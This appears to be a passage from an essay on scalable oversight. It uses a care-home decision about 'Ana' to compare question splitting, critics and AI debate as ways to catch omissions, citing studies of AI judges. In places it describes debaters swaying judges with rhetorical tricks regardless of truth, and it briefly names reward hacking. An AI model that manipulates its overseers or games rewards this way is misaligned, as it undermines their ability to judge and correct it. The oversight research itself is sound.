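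The root should pool the subquestions rather than the verdicts. If it ran three separate trees and took the majority verdict, omissions in two of them could decide the case, and at least two trees would have omissions 21.6% of the time even if the mistakes were independent. Pooling takes more work at the next stage, because the root may have to send out nine subquestions, minus any duplicates, instead of three.

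The 30% is far too optimistic for the promise. If none of the three has read page 9, each of them misses it every time. The connection involving the neighbour is more likely to be found, because a different split can put the two facts in the same slice. Someone might ask "How does Ana manage from day to day?" and attach both the medical record and the accounts, and whoever answers could connect the two facts without anyone having planned it.

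*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) provides indirect evidence that a panel's variety matters more than its size. In the study, panels of AI judges chose between two factual claims after reading a debate. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven made no significant difference. When seven judges discussed the question, panels that mixed several models and personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% correct, while panels of identical models fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The judges were choosing answers, not questions, so the result supports using different models to split questions, but doesn't show how much that would help.

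### A critic who reads the whole file

A critic has everything it needs to find all three omissions, because it receives the complete file and the root's three subquestions, and its only task is to identify what the subquestions leave out.

A judge that reads everything can still miss what has been left out, though. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* had AI judges score 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one correct note and one flawed one, with the full transcript of the consultation available. When the flaw was something added or altered, the eight judge designs ranked the flawed note lower 79–94% of the time, counting ties as half. When the flaw was an omission, they did so 50–63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. On single notes, the best of the scoring designs caught 8.3% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the correct notes.

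Checking the note against a list of facts improved these results. In one version, the model that listed the transcript's facts never saw the note. In the other, a single prompt asked the model to list the facts and check the note. The last column below combines each version's rates with the earlier assumption that 20% of splits leave out something important.

| Method | Omissions caught | Correct notes flagged | Share of flags that would be right |
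|---|---|---|---|
| List made without seeing the note | 24.6% | 2.7% | 69% |
| Single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 60% |

So Ana's critic should list what matters in the file before it sees the root's subquestions, then check whether the subquestions cover each item. This order also keeps the root's view of the case from shaping the list.

Even the better method missed almost two thirds of the omissions, and its task was easier than the critic's would be, because it is easier to tell whether a note records a penicillin allergy than whether a split takes account of a promise. Both methods also failed when the note still mentioned the missing fact in passing elsewhere. A critic might similarly count the promise as covered because one subquestion already concerns the son's family. People may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions. In a study of AI-drafted messages that the researchers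 cite, physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, but they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

A critic with the root's moral blind spots could also read page 9 and leave the promise off its list.

### An opponent who gains by naming the omission

Debate gives each debater a reason to look for what the other left out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) illustrates this with a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge may never have thought about passports, but Alice brings them up because it helps her win.

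Debate rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the material is too long for the judge to read, the debaters reveal short extracts, and the rules have to ensure that the extracts are genuine. In Ana's case, one debater recommends the move and the other quotes page 9. The first can then answer, perhaps by quoting a later letter in which Ana released her son from the promise. Debate should therefore filter out more false alarms than a lone critic, whose objections no one answers.

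The opponent can use the information about the neighbour in the same way. It has read both documents, so it can tell the root that the case for moving Ana assumes she lives without help, then quote the two lines that suggest otherwise.

As Collman argued, a debater will use whatever sways the judge, even if it ignores the question. But knowing that the debaters have read everything also helps the judge. According to *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026), economists who study how interested parties reveal evidence have long emphasised drawing sceptical inferences from silence. If the root asks whether the file shows that Ana agreed to move, and the debater who favours the move says nothing, the root can reasonably suspect that the file doesn't show it.

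Irving and colleagues had two doubts about debate that apply to moral questions. The first was that a debate follows one line of argument, whereas many judgments combine several. They thought debate would handle this perfectly if the considerations simply added up, but were unsure about other cases. The promise does not just add to the other considerations, so a debater who quotes page 9 would also have to explain how the promise changes the weight of the son's relief. The second doubt was whether argument can move people away from "initially wrong moral sentiments".

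### What a proof about debate assumes

Recent theory gives debate strong guarantees, but only for splits that have already passed a soundness test. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) defines this test precisely.

Let L(x) be the correct yes-or-no answer to a question x. A decomposition consists of x and a list of subquestions y₁, …, y_q. An aggregator M is a procedure that receives the decomposition and a list of proposed answers z₁, …, z_q. It may reject the decomposition, whatever the answers are. If it accepts, it returns yes or no, and it must satisfy this condition:

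if zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i, then M(x, y, z) = L(x).

Under this definition, once the aggregator accepts a split, correct subanswers always produce the correct verdict. The root's split of Ana's case produces the wrong verdict from three correct subanswers, so any aggregator that meets the definition must reject that split.

In the debate, Alice answers the main question, splits it into subquestions and answers each one. She loses at once if the aggregator rejects her split, and she also loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to small errors in the subanswers. Otherwise Bob picks a subquestion at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, and Alice splits that one. After d rounds, a person judges the single small question that remains.

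For example, suppose a claim is true if most published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers. That is at least a quarter of the ones she cited, so Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one she lied about. The sensitivity, written ρ, is 4 here. If the conclusion instead requires all of 100 subclaims to be true, a single false one is enough to overturn it. Bob may then have only a 1 in 100 chance of picking it, and ρ is 100.

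The paper proves three things:

- An honest Alice can always win if she can solve the subquestions and the problem has a tree of splits whose sensitivity never exceeds ρ.
- If her main answer is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, whatever strategy she uses.
- No other protocol that learns about human judgment only by asking for verdicts can do fundamentally better, because it would also need on the order of ρᵈ of them.

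With ρ = 4 and three rounds, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a wrong answer, so about 190 repetitions give a 95% chance of exposing it. Checking the whole tree with 99 subclaims per split would take 970,299 judgments.

The second result depends on the aggregator being sound at every step. If Alice's answer is wrong and a sound aggregator has accepted her split, at least one subanswer must be false, so Bob has an error to find. But if the aggregator mistakenly accepted the root's split in Ana's case, every subanswer would be true, and Bob could not catch Alice however many times he repeated the debate.

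Li and colleagues treat the aggregator as a simple procedure that everyone agrees on beforehand, and require that people can easily verify that it meets the definition. The aggregator may reject sound splits that are hard to verify, as long as it accepts most of the obviously valid ones. Assuming that such an aggregator exists means assuming that the hard part of detecting a framing error is already solved.

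For a moral question, the aggregator could use a checklist and accept a split only if it contains a question for each of Ross's duties, including one about promises. This check would be simple to apply and would reject the root's original split. But Ross's list may be incomplete, and somebody still has to weigh the answers, so correct subanswers would not guarantee a correct verdict.

The splitter could also be required to state the assumption as an extra subclaim, "Nothing else in the file would change the verdict." This puts Holton's "that's it" in a form an opponent can attack. The omission makes the subclaim false, and Bob can refute it by quoting page 9.

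However, the extra subclaim covers 100 pages. If Alice splits it into 100 statements of the form "Page n contains nothing that would change the verdict", all of them have to be true and ρ is 100. A Bob who picks at random will rarely pick page 9. A Bob who has read the file can go straight to it, but that takes more ability than this protocol requires. Li and colleagues point out that their Bob needs to understand only the structure of the argument, while in the original form of debate he has to know which subanswer is wrong. To find an omission, Bob seems to need the ability that the original form requires.

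The page-by-page version fails completely in the neighbour's case. Neither page would change the verdict by itself, so the statement about each page is true, even though the two pages together would change it. Splitting by page leaves out combinations of pages, which is itself a framing error.

### Judges who have not read the text

Many experiments on debate put the judge in the root's position by hiding the text from them. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes debates about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the debaters have read and the judge hasn't. The debaters can show the judge verified quotations from it. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is right half the time. Michael's group hired half of New York University's debate team as debaters, and judges did significantly better with debate than with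 consultancy.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that this advantage shrinks when the judge can also read the passage. So part of the benefit seems to come from giving the judge evidence, not from better reasoning about it. A root that hasn't read page 9 needs to be given the evidence in the same way.

Their own experiments used programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, a copy of that model criticised or endorsed it, and a weaker model judged. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7–16 points in three of five pairs of models and had no effect in the other two. It helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it.

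Removing the later rounds made no measurable difference, so one independent critique gave most of the benefit. However, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used debate during training, found that an extra round helped more when the judge was weaker. In Ana's case, a single critic might do almost as well as a full debate if it quotes page 9 to the root and the root then opens that page.

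Judges who depend on debaters are also easier to mislead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to identify the culprit in a detective story they had not read. Each person read one debate between two AI systems that accused different suspects. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as needless length, jargon or a logical fallacy. These tricks moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether or not that side was right. The researchers used only tricks that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect.

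Speaking order mattered more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This is worrying for Ana, because the debater who names an omission will usually be replying to someone else's recommendation. The experiment also barred new evidence from the final rebuttals. A debate meant to expose omissions should drop that rule, because otherwise page 9 might come up too late to count. More encouragingly, Liu and colleagues found that among people who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. That doesn't prove attention to evidence caused the difference, but it is a reason to make debaters quote the file.

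Debate also helps some people who start with the wrong belief. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 sessions with debate, but went from 61.4% to 60.0% across another 448 with a single adviser. In a similar test by Carro and colleagues on little-known scientific topics, debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again brought no improvement. Most of their AI judges showed no comparable improvement, which is a reason to avoid putting a weak model at the root.

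### Debates about moral questions

These results concern questions with known answers. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) tested debate on subjective questions, but without correct answers it could not measure whether judges became more accurate.

In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), three language models discussed 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The format of the debate and the order of speaking influenced whom the models blamed. A root could repeat the debate with the speaking order reversed and treat the verdict as unreliable if it changes, although a stable verdict could still be wrong.

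Training a model to argue well about morality may not make it a better critic either. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model rewarded in training for the quality of its moral arguments. After training, the model changed its verdict about half as often when the same dilemma was presented differently, but its accuracy on other moral tests fell. It also became more willing to accept a question's framing, whereas a critic of the root's split should challenge the framing.

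Michael gives a more basic reason why success on factual questions may not carry over. Debaters need to know what a person values to know which arguments are relevant, and people are often mistaken about what they want. If the debaters in Ana's case are trying to persuade someone who cares mainly about her safety, the promise may not be a winning argument, so neither has much reason to raise it. He also points out that researchers have done little work on choosing between two wrong answers. For Ana, this could be a debate over which of two care homes is better.

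### The four checks compared

The table assumes that everyone involved recognises a consideration as morally relevant once they see it.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking how to split | Ana's wishes; the promise too if the answerer has the file and reads every page | The neighbour, unless someone compares pages | One extra question, or about 25 person-hours to read the file page by page |
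| Several separate splits | Ana's wishes, if the splitters don't share a blind spot; the neighbour if one split puts both documents in one slice | The promise, if nobody has read page 9 | Two or more extra splits and up to three times as many subquestions |
| Whole-file critic | Potentially all three | Many omissions even with the full text, to judge by the clinical notes | One complete reading, plus time to check each objection |
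| Debate with full access | Potentially all three, with a chance to rebut false alarms | Omissions that neither debater notices or expects to win with | Two complete readings, several rounds and a judge who can resist rhetoric |

The first two checks take little enough effort to use on every case. The critic and the debate can find more errors, but both depend on somebody reading the whole file.

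### Why not let the reader decide?

If a trustworthy person has read all of Ana's file, it is simplest to abandon the tree and ask that person whether Ana should move. This is the main objection to using critics and debaters with full access, because splitting the question was supposed to make such a reader unnecessary.

One reply is that finding an omission may be easier than reaching a verdict. A critic can point to the promise on page 9 without deciding how much it weighs against two falls. The root can check the objection by reading that page, so it doesn't have to trust the critic's moral judgment. But it still has to trust the critic to speak up, since a critic who wanted Ana to move could leave out the promise. Debate reduces that problem by giving someone else a reason to mention the promise.

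But finding what is missing is itself difficult. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared how well language models judge whether an item belongs in a set with how well they list the whole set. On word lists with known answers, judging scores rose with model size from 0.60 to 0.77, while listing scores rose from 0.26 to 0.48. When the researchers planted errors in answer keys, models found wrongly included items six to seven times as often as missing ones.

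In this reply, the root has the easier job of judging an omission that someone has named. The critic has the harder job of finding the omission, and nothing in these results suggests that this is easier than deciding what Ana's son should do. But Chen and colleagues found that extra reasoning closed the gap almost completely for GPT-5.1 when a short rule defined the set. "List every promise in the file" is close to such a rule, but "list everything that matters morally" is not.

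For a file of 100 pages, the objection seems right. A person can read it in an afternoon and a current language model can read it at once, so the root should read it before choosing any questions. It could still use a tree for the detailed work and a critic as a second reader. The reply matters more when the file is too long for any one reader. But then the critic also has to divide the reading, and facts as far apart as the neighbour's visits and payments may again go to different readers.
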